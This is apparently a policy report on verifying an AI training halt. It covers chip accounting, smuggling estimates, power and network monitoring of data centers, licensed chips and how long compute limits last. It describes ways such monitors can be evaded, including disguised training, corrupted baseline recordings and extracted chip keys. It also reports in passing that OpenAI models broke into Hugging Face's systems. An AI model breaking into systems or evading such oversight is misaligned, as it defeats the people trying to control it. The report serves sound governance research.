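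The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, suggests what a remainder would look like. According to press reports cited by Epoch, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only some 86,000 at its sites. Epoch's conversion puts the difference of about 50,000 chips at roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in 26 days. C4ADS found that the company has a web of owners who may have ties to China, but nobody has proved that the unaccounted-for chips went there. They might have been in storage or at a site outside the catalogue, and Epoch treats the case as uncertain in its model. An unexplained difference at one customer can therefore be as large as the hidden cluster in the example, and even Nvidia's own check did not establish where the chips were.

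Epoch's wider estimate of smuggling shows how little can be recovered after chips are sold. One calculation adds up the chips reported as diverted in indictments and journalism, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by their probable sales. The medians are about 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch puts it between 10 and 80 percent, with a central guess of 25 percent based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000.

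The smuggled chips were about 3 percent of the world stock, so they don't prove that counting fails. Roughly 97 percent of chips went to their recorded destinations, or at least somewhere legal. The smuggled chips also went missing under a system not designed for a complete count. Smugglers of American technology to China have rarely faced criminal or civil penalties, according to the Center for New American Security's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs "know your customer" checks or something similar even to enforce its existing policies. Stricter rules would reduce the leakage, but mostly for future sales.

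### Asking a chip where it is

A chip could also report its own location. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a method based on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key unique to it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Hong Kong could not answer a server in Singapore that fast, because the two are about 2,600 kilometers apart and the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The main way to cheat is to extract the key and put it in a different machine.

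Companies already have some of this. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google tracked the location of the AI chips in its own data centers for security. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, using the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers would choose whether to install it, and it would work first on the newer Blackwell chips, which have better security features than earlier models. Nvidia has firmly opposed anything that would let an outsider disable a chip, but reporting a location does not require that. (Chips that restrict what they compute are a separate matter, and come up in the next section.)

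Chips already sold are harder to cover, mainly because their owners have to cooperate. The H100 demonstration that Transformer reported suggests that at least some older chips can respond to a location check, but the owner has to install the software and keep the chip connected, and a smuggler will do neither. Nvidia could require a location check before it supplies software updates, but a smuggler could keep using the old version. The checks would still help inspectors identify the chips that don't respond. If 98 percent of the chips on a list responded, inspectors could concentrate on the other 2 percent, but they would first need to build that list from the sales records.

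The main American bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster backed a House version. As introduced, the bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It also requires exporters to report chips that turn up in the wrong place or show signs of tampering. Any version that the present Congress has not enacted by the time it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

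Even if the bill passed quickly, it would help an off switch less than it would help export controls, because it is aimed at chips leaving the country. About 28 percent of computing power ends up outside the United States. At the present growth rate, chips sold after a given date make up 62 percent of the stock a year later. Multiplying the two gives 17 percent, the most the rule could cover after its first year. The true figure would be lower because the 28 percent includes Chinese-made chips. A government that wanted a halt would have to extend the requirement to domestic sales, which is politically different from keeping Nvidia's chips away from China.

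### Three governments that declared their weapons

Inspectors have tried before to account for dangerous materials that already existed. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn. It did not disclose that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons until President F. W. de Klerk announced it in March 1993. Meanwhile, inspectors had found that the declared uranium did not seem to match what the enrichment plant should have produced. They worked through the plant's operating records, interviewed staff, and concluded in 1993 that the amounts were consistent. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who worked for the agency, described the investigation in its bulletin in 1995.

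The inspectors succeeded, but the conditions were unusually good. South Africa's government had given up its nuclear weapons and wanted the world to believe it, and the material came from a small number of facilities. The work still took about two years. It also depended on the plant's production records, which South Africa had kept even though it had destroyed much of the documentation on the weapons themselves.

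Libya is a less reassuring example. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. Muammar Gaddafi's government held back a further stock, including several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard, and international inspectors visited for years without finding it. The new government declared it in late 2011, after Gaddafi's fall. No outside supplier had a record of how much Libya had made, so nobody could check the original declaration against an independent total.

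Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2013, during a civil war and under threat of American air strikes. An international operation had removed them by the following June. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then spent a decade questioning gaps in the declaration, which the government repeatedly amended. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the organization said there might be more than 100 sites to examine, far more than Assad had declared.

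Chips made by TSMC are closer to the South African case, because the factory has records that the eventual owner cannot alter. Chips made in China are closer to the Libyan case, since outsiders would have only the government's word and their own intelligence. A cluster is harder to hide than a shell, which can lie in a bunker for years, because a cluster draws power, needs cooling and replacement parts, and employs people who might talk. Syria's incomplete declaration still made the world safer, because it led to the destruction of most of the country's known stockpile, but a mostly complete halt on AI training helps less if the remaining chips are enough to finish the dangerous system.

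### What has to go on record now

Finding the chips at large sites can wait, because the owners keep inventories, the buildings will still be there, and commercial satellite companies keep old images. Within weeks of a decision, a government with the legal power could compel the five biggest owners to declare their chips, and could follow up with sampling inspections. That would cover perhaps 70 percent of the stock, and more once the other large cloud companies were included.

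Records of the remaining chips are less durable. US export rules require companies to keep their records for five years, and H100s first shipped in late 2022, so exporters may begin to discard the earliest records from late 2027. Resellers are a bigger problem because many are small companies that can close at any time, and a broker who sold 300 chips for cash may have kept no paperwork. Once hardware is gone, nobody can check a claim that it was scrapped. The evidence about these chips therefore fails the condition that it must not decay while the government waits.

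Fairly little therefore needs to start now. Makers would keep the serial number, first buyer and delivery address of every AI chip they have sold. Owners would report each resale and get proof of destruction for each chip they scrap. TSMC and the memory companies would keep their production totals, which could be used to check everyone else's records. Most of this information already exists, so the main new burden would be reporting resales, and the United States and Taiwan could impose most of the rules without a treaty. Intelligence agencies would have to estimate Chinese production as it happens, because Beijing might never share its records.

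Delay matters because the stock of chips is growing so fast. The world added about 11 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, or 1.8 million a month, so one month of poorly recorded sales includes eighteen times as many as it takes to do 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A register of new sales would cover about 85 percent of the stock after two years at the present rate of growth, but it would not cover the chips that smugglers have already taken. Most of those will wear out between 2027 and 2031, and a government that ordered a halt before then would have to assume that somebody was still using them.

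## Checking what the chips are used for

Once officials have found a large data center, the difficulty of checking it depends on how much of its work they allow to continue. A government that switches off every large cluster must verify only that they are off. If it wants hospitals, firms and ordinary users to keep their AI services, it must verify that the clusters still running are doing inference and not training a forbidden model.

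### Off for everyone, or only for some

An electricity meter can provide most of the evidence needed to verify a total shutdown. If power use at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents falls from about 90 megawatts to below 1, at most roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents are still running, far too few for a large training run. Inspectors would open the breakers, seal them, check the backup generators and return occasionally. They would learn nothing about anyone's models, so the owner would have little reason to object on grounds of trade secrets.

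Switching off a data center to stop training also stops everything else on the site. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch the data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check, because more precise tools aren't ready. With those tools, governments could let the data centers turn back on. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes two ways to check what the chips are then used for. Inference-only verification establishes that the chips run permitted models and train nothing. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a cap on FLOP. It is probably harder, but it lets some development continue. Lui warns against putting most of the field's effort into inference-only verification.

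Exempting small clusters would make a total shutdown less disruptive. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend first excluding as much computing power as possible from checks on the grounds that it could not support a large training run. A hospital's isolated cluster of 100 H100s would take about 80 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so nobody has to check what it computes. But many hospitals and firms use AI through the large cloud companies, so a government that relied on this exemption would have to move essential services to small sites before a shutdown.

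### Measuring the electric current

Each training step has a forward pass through the network, a backward pass that calculates how to change each parameter, and an update. Inference has only the forward pass. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current during each training step.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training from readings that chips already report, such as power and memory use. Their classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, was correct about 98 percent of the time across nine types of chip. Against the hardest disguise they tried, it caught only 43 percent of the training. A more basic problem is that the operator's own software reports these readings, so the inspector has to trust the operator.

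Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 downloadable language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training in four ways and recorded 680 more samples. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had been trained on the other three but not on that one. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra rule aimed at the update raised the fourth figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which helps an inspector even when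 a disguise works, because the violator needs more time or more chips.

Nobody can list every disguise in advance, so *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests for departures from declared work instead of known disguises. The operator declares what a chip will do, the inspector records the current while the chip does it, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different. Kimpson gave the monitor no examples of training beforehand. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within about 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

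An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI computing. The method depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. If they are incomplete, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but a corrupt recording can make it miss training without raising an alarm. When the monitor relied on a recording from a single session, it flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training.

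The experiment used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, tiny by frontier standards. If each of 100,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. A large training run ought to set off thousands of monitors at once, so inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, but that needs testing on a real cluster.

Power readings can also limit how much computing took place, whatever its kind, because every operation costs energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide a machine's energy use into three parts:

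total energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead

The meter shows only total energy use. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the overhead varies too, so the inspector knows both only within a range. The inspector estimates how much work might be hidden by dividing the unexplained energy by the energy each hidden operation uses. Suppose declared work fills half of a machine's capacity, its energy per operation is uncertain by 20 percent, and hidden operations use about the same energy. Hidden work using 10 percent of the machine's capacity could then go unnoticed, even if the inspector knew the overhead exactly.

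The real uncertainty is larger. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the worst case. (The figure can exceed 1 because chips run faster in some number formats than in others.) They also found a way to hide at least 0.41 times capacity. If the inspector could re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 0.059. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 0.41 of peak capacity would yield 10^26 FLOP in 28 days, while 0.059 would take six and a half months. These times are only illustrative because they apply A100 measurements to a different chip.

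A single meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, looks for the rhythm of training in a building's total power draw, but so far only in simulations.

### Copying the traffic and repeating the work

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make slowing down possible. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm in this field, hosted the H200 equipment for Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment and for Kimpson's. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that the firm is building on a rack of H200s. The pilot combines network taps with re-running declared work.

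A network tap copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes a scheme in which the operator first declares its programs, data and models. The tap then records the time of each message and a hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if the contents do. The operator keeps the contents. Later, an inspector can ask to see some of them, confirm that they match the hashes, and check that the declared work accounts for all the traffic. The main weakness is that some information might travel in forms the taps don't record.

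Taps on the cables between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of its price, nacicankaya estimated in April 2026. The links inside the data center carry far more data, so taps there would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent and would probably record only random samples. Optical fiber is fairly easy to tap because a simple device can split the light. Copper cables, which connect chips over short distances, need new equipment from makers of switches or signal boosters, and getting that equipment into manufacturing would take at least a year.

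The other half of the pilot checks whether an answer came from the declared model. An inspector takes a random sample of answers, feeds each one with its prompt through a trusted copy of the model, and compares the text with what the copy would have written. Small rounding differences complicate the comparison. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although its settings allowed no random choices. In the paper's own method, both sides use the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. More than 98 percent of tokens then match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three possibilities. From 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly. Checking is also faster than answering, because chips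 often process a finished text three to five times as fast as they write one.

Re-running shows that the sampled answers are genuine, but not what else the chips were doing. The taps can help detect undeclared work, since work that needs outside data or many linked chips should leave unexplained traffic. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including the failures.

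To re-run answers, an inspector needs a copy of the model, which is probably its developer's most valuable secret. Cryptography might remove that need. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves mathematically that the model produced each response. Such proofs have been extremely slow. One earlier system that Karvonen and colleagues describe took about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Anthropic suggests the proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, though a proof about one answer doesn't show what else the machine was used for.

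### Slowing the links, watching the building

A government could restrict the traffic between chips instead of monitoring it. Chips that train a large model together have to keep exchanging their corrections to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes per step. A link that carries 1 gigabit a second would need about four and a half hours to send it, so 10,000 steps would take five years. Sending text takes far less capacity, since a server writing 10,000 tokens a second sends out less than half a megabit a second. A rule could therefore allow fast links within a group of servers large enough to run a model and only slow links between groups.

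Inspectors could enforce a crude version of this limit by removing cables and switches, and could tell by looking whether anyone had put them back. Al Ramiah and colleagues list fixed configurations of chips, which would build a similar limit into the hardware. Such limits become less effective as researchers learn to train models with less communication between chips, and they don't prevent anyone from training a model small enough to fit within one group of chips.

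Cameras can protect the seals, taps and probes that inspectors leave behind, though they cannot show what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) proposes using cameras to help ensure that nobody removes chips or tampers with the monitoring equipment. It also proposes comparing data centers with their declared designs, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with nuclear buildings, to help rule out hidden rooms full of undeclared computers. Cameras and tamper-evident seals need little development because nuclear inspectors have used them for decades.

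### Chips that stop without a license

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that run only with a valid license. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, each controlling a function the chip needs to work. A circuit would generate a random number and send it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority would sign a license for that number. After checking the signature, the circuit would add to its allowance, which the chip uses up as it computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit would block the function it controls.

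The authority could halt chips it cannot find by refusing to renew their licenses, whereas an "off" signal might never reach a shielded chip with no internet connection. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip the size of an H100.

This is still only a proposal, meant for upcoming chips. Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) puts the license check in firmware, the basic software built into a chip. That would be quicker to deploy, but Petrie considers it more vulnerable to physical attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder version, in which a chip might only slow down when its license expires.

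A license check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, so a selective halt would still need some other way to decide which sites get renewals. The length of the license determines how fast a halt takes effect. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, to give owners time to restore a failed connection, but some chips would then keep running for days after the authority stopped renewing licenses. Anyone who stole the signing keys could license any number of chips, and if every copy of the keys were lost, the chips would never work again. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to sign.

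The larger problem is the chips already in use. If every chip sold from today had a license check, then at the present rate of growth, 62 percent of the world's AI computing power would depend on licenses after a year. But the older chips would still run without a license, and there are far more of them than a violator needs.

More elaborate chips might check the training itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests installing them only in the data centers that train the most powerful models, where the chips could confirm that a model stays below an agreed size or passes agreed safety tests. This would be training verification in Lui's sense and would let some frontier development resume.

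### When a dangerous model already exists

Most of these checks aim to prevent large training runs. Scher and Thiergart call this a proxy, because people understand the dangers of AI too poorly to ban dangerous development directly. The proxy works best before anyone has finished a dangerous model, since a halt on training doesn't stop an existing model from running. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were already running, so a ban on new training runs would not have stopped them.

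Developers also use finished models for AI research, so unrestricted inference can speed up work on the next model. Amodo suggests verifying, for example, that the model a company uses for its internal research is a specific one that has passed certain tests. A current probe that identifies a workload as inference does not establish this. Re-running a sample of the model's answers could establish it for those answers.

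The exemption for small clusters also becomes much riskier. The hospital's 100 chips would need 80 years to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, but they might run a finished one on the day somebody copied it there. A government would have to watch many more sites to stop a dangerous model everywhere than to stop only training. This is a strong reason to use the switch early, or at least to keep the most capable models from being stolen or released.

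### What a short shutdown leaves time for

The table gives rough judgments for a total shutdown of about six months, assuming that governments have the legal power to enter the sites.

| Method | Stage in late 2026 | Ready within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Meters, seals, cameras, inspectors | Established in other industries | Yes, within weeks at the largest sites |
| Removing links between groups of servers | Simple, but apparently untested as a control | Yes, in a crude form |
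| Taps on outside connections | Parts on sale, pilot under way | Probably, at the largest sites |
| Re-running sampled answers | Working software, pilot under way | Probably, if developers provide their models |
| Current probes on chips | Tested on single chips | Only at some sites, if larger tests succeed |
| Taps on links inside the data center | Parts exist for fiber, not for copper | Partly for fiber, no for copper |
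| Cryptographic proof of inference | Research | Unlikely for frontier models |
| Licenses in firmware | Design | Doubtful without the manufacturer's help and prior testing |
| Licenses in hardware | Design | No, they need new chips |

Some of this work cannot happen while the chips are off. Inspectors can record what permitted inference looks like only while the chips are running it. Data centers would probably have to come back online one at a time, under close supervision, starting with those that run the services people missed most.

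Six months is enough time to install equipment that already works, but probably not to invent it. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya argues that doing the research in advance could be decisive if leaders agree that the risk is extreme and time is short. The field is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research group FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a May meeting on how outsiders can verify AI systems. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

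Workload checks mostly don't have to exist before a halt, because a government can stop large training runs by cutting the power. But it would have to keep the power off until the checks are ready, and a government that expects to close hospitals' AI services for years may never give the order. Finishing the research and running pilots at a few large sites beforehand would shorten the shutdown without requiring monitors in every data center. Hardware licenses need a much earlier start, because manufacturers would have to add the circuits years before a halt. Even then, the government would need other ways to control older chips until they wore out.

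## How long a limit on computing power keeps working

Meters, taps and licenses can all help enforce a limit on the size of training runs. But the limit prevents a dangerous model only while training one takes more computation than the limit allows. The amount needed falls every year as researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of computation yields. If the switch goes unused for a few years, a dangerous training run could fit under the limit, and the switch would not stop it even if it still worked as designed.

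### The formula

Let C be the computation a dangerous system would need today, L the limit, and g the factor by which the need shrinks each year. After t years the need is C/g^t. The limit stops working when this equals L, so:

t = ln(C/L) / ln(g)

Suppose C is 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of the largest training run known to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, and L is 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. C/L is then 1,000. The limit lasts about 6.3 years if the computing power needed falls threefold a year, and 3 years if it falls tenfold a year.

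C is a guess, since Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. But because the formula uses logarithms, a tenfold error in C changes the estimate of how long the limit lasts by only 2.1 years at the slower rate and 1 year at the faster one. A sudden tenfold gain in efficiency would shorten that time by the same amounts, and at least one such gain has already happened. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gain from early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at roughly tenfold on some benchmarks.

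The formula also assumes that g stays constant, is the same for small and large training runs, and doesn't change when a halt begins. All three assumptions are doubtful, and g is hard to measure.

### Measurements of efficiency

Researchers estimate g by collecting models whose release dates, training computation and benchmark scores they know or can guess, then working out how quickly the computation needed to reach a given score has fallen. The usual figure, about 3, comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6.

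Several later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its main method gives a factor of 6 per year. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least computation. For 2023 to 2025, the median line gives a factor of 16 per year and a weighted average gives 60. The post forecasts 20 for the following year.

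A commenter on the full post objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 produce most of the high figure. Their developers had made up for poor efficiency by using a lot of computation, so almost any later model looked efficient by comparison. This is a good objection to using the post to measure research progress, but it matters less for a limit on computing power. The first dangerous model might also be inefficient, and imitators would then need far less computation than its developer did.

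The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is lower again. It pools four measurements and gets a rate equivalent to a factor of 2.5 a year. The main measurement comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which tracks how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls on open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That is the cost of running models, so it is an imperfect guide to how long a limit on training would keep working. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, guesses a factor of 10 a year after counting all stages of training, but says the guess might change from day to day.

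| Source | Yearly factor g (range) | Life of the example limit (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 7.5 years (3.4–16) |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 5.9 years (3.6–16) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 (2–50) | 3.9 years (1.8–10) |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | 3 years (1.8–10) |
| MIRI | 20 (2–200) | 2.3 years (1.3–10) |

Part of the disagreement may be about data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds improvement by a factor of only 1.6 a year when the training data and the size of the model stay fixed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han (2026), compares the model designs and web text of 2019 with those of 2025. It attributes most of the improvement to better text, though it warns against concluding from this that work on the models mattered much less. Both results suggest that developers who want to train a capable model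 under the limit, and anyone trying to stop them, should worry about data as much as algorithms.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most of these estimates treat an improvement as equally useful at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed its improvements one at a time to see how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. They also compared Transformers with an older design, the LSTM, at several sizes. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

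Extrapolating to the larger training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training efficiency has improved about 3,360-fold in total since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from the switch to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and training text. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold.

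*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organization Forethought, applies this to a halt. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose budgets kept growing, but only every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. In the formula, the example limit lasts 10.8 years at the slower rate and 5.8 at the faster one. The paper concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that banning research would be less necessary.

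The switch probably gets less help from this than the calculation suggests. The limit in the example, 10^24 FLOP, is a million times larger than a budget of 10^18 and almost 80 times the size that Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023, so a developer working just under the limit would already get the large-scale gains. How long the limit keeps working depends on whether the techniques that researchers discover next, at 10^27 and above, will also help at 10^24, which nobody has measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency estimates at several scales among the data that researchers still need. Epoch AI notes that the 2025 experiments stopped at 10^18, so the results for modern training runs depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

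Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate, so a halt would probably slow research on algorithms as well. An off switch doesn't slow that research until it is used, so waiting may do more harm than it seems. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability shrinks tenfold a year while developers keep scaling up, and threefold a year once a halt begins. Each year of waiting would then shorten the useful life of the later halt by 2.1 years.

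### When AI systems do the research

AI systems could also speed up efficiency research. If they made it three times as fast, the limit would last 2.1 years instead of 6.3 at the slower rate of progress, and 1 year instead of 3 at the faster rate.

Present data don't settle whether such a speed-up would sustain itself. Tadepalli models AI research with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers, which is somewhat like a halt that lets existing models keep running. In the model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over research tasks fast enough and each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against treating that share as a probability. The model also leaves out the computing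 power that researchers need for experiments, which a halt would restrict.

Other work examines what could limit the acceleration of AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

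As of July, direct measurements showed that AI agents had only a modest ability to speed up AI training. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared agents with people at speeding up the training of a small language model (METR 2026). A further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. In preliminary runs, people became better value than the agents once the budget passed a threshold between zero and $3,000. Stronger models have come out since.

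### Training one model at many sites

A limit also depends on inspectors being able to detect the runs that exceed it. In decentralized training, developers train one model on chips spread over many sites, so sites that are each too small to need monitoring might together exceed the limit.

The largest decentralized training runs so far have used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's total, according to Epoch AI figures reported by Import AI (2026). Decentralized runs have been growing about 20-fold a year and frontier runs about 5-fold. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and disappear in about five years. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI doubts that the gap will disappear. It considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but thinks decentralized developers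 are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

Two runs from 2026 are consistent with those doubts. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, according to TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed*. At six FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI had already reported. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B the new record, but that record is for model size rather than training computation. Orion's developers used 48 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in five data centers, with about the combined computing power of 15 H100s. At the reported 65 percent of centralized speed, those chips would need nearly four years to match Covenant's computation.

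Communication between machines is the main technical obstacle. Epoch AI notes that a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, so one full set of corrections for a model of Covenant's size would take more than five hours to send. Developers get around this by compressing the data and exchanging it less often. Orion's developers also divided the model among the machines. This allows larger models, but Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* explains that it makes every training step depend on transferring a huge amount of data.

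A company can also spread a run over several very large sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, is possible this way. Those sites would be as easy to spot as any other big data center, so they pose little problem for the switch.

Comparing decentralized groups with the frontier is somewhat misleading for judging a halt, because what matters is how far they are from the limit. They are already within a factor of about two of 10^24 FLOP. At Orion's relative speed, reaching 10^24 within a year would take fewer than ten clusters of 16 H100s, while reaching 10^26 would take hundreds, a large project that would be difficult to keep secret.

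### What open-weight models change

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and a limit on training does not affect copies people already have. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that the parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Open release also reduces the computation needed to build the next model. A developer can continue training a finished model instead of starting from nothing, or use it to produce training examples for a smaller one. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the computation. That is more than a thirtyfold reduction, as much as three years of progress at g = 3. Such a reduction is possible only if the larger model already exists, so a halt is more useful before a nearly dangerous model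 is in circulation than after.

The best open models have generally trailed the best closed models by months on benchmarks, though benchmarks may track dangerous abilities poorly. A legislature can take longer than that to pass a law. If a government started work on a release ban when a closed model first showed a dangerous capability, an open model might have the same capability before the ban took effect.

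### Ways to restore the limit

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold. To keep the same protection, a government would have to divide L by g every year. Over three years, that is a factor of 27 if g is 3, and 1,000 if g is 10. Scher and colleagues show that the draft treaty's ceiling is already below the computation used for two well-known open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. A thousandfold cut would lower the ceiling to 10^21 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in under two days. Many university laboratories would then need permission for routine work.

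Lowering the threshold also does little unless inspectors monitor the clusters that could exceed it. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to perform 10^22. Barnett suggests also capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to watch for the traffic of distributed training, though competent adversaries might defeat that. Barnett thinks controlling AI by limiting computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

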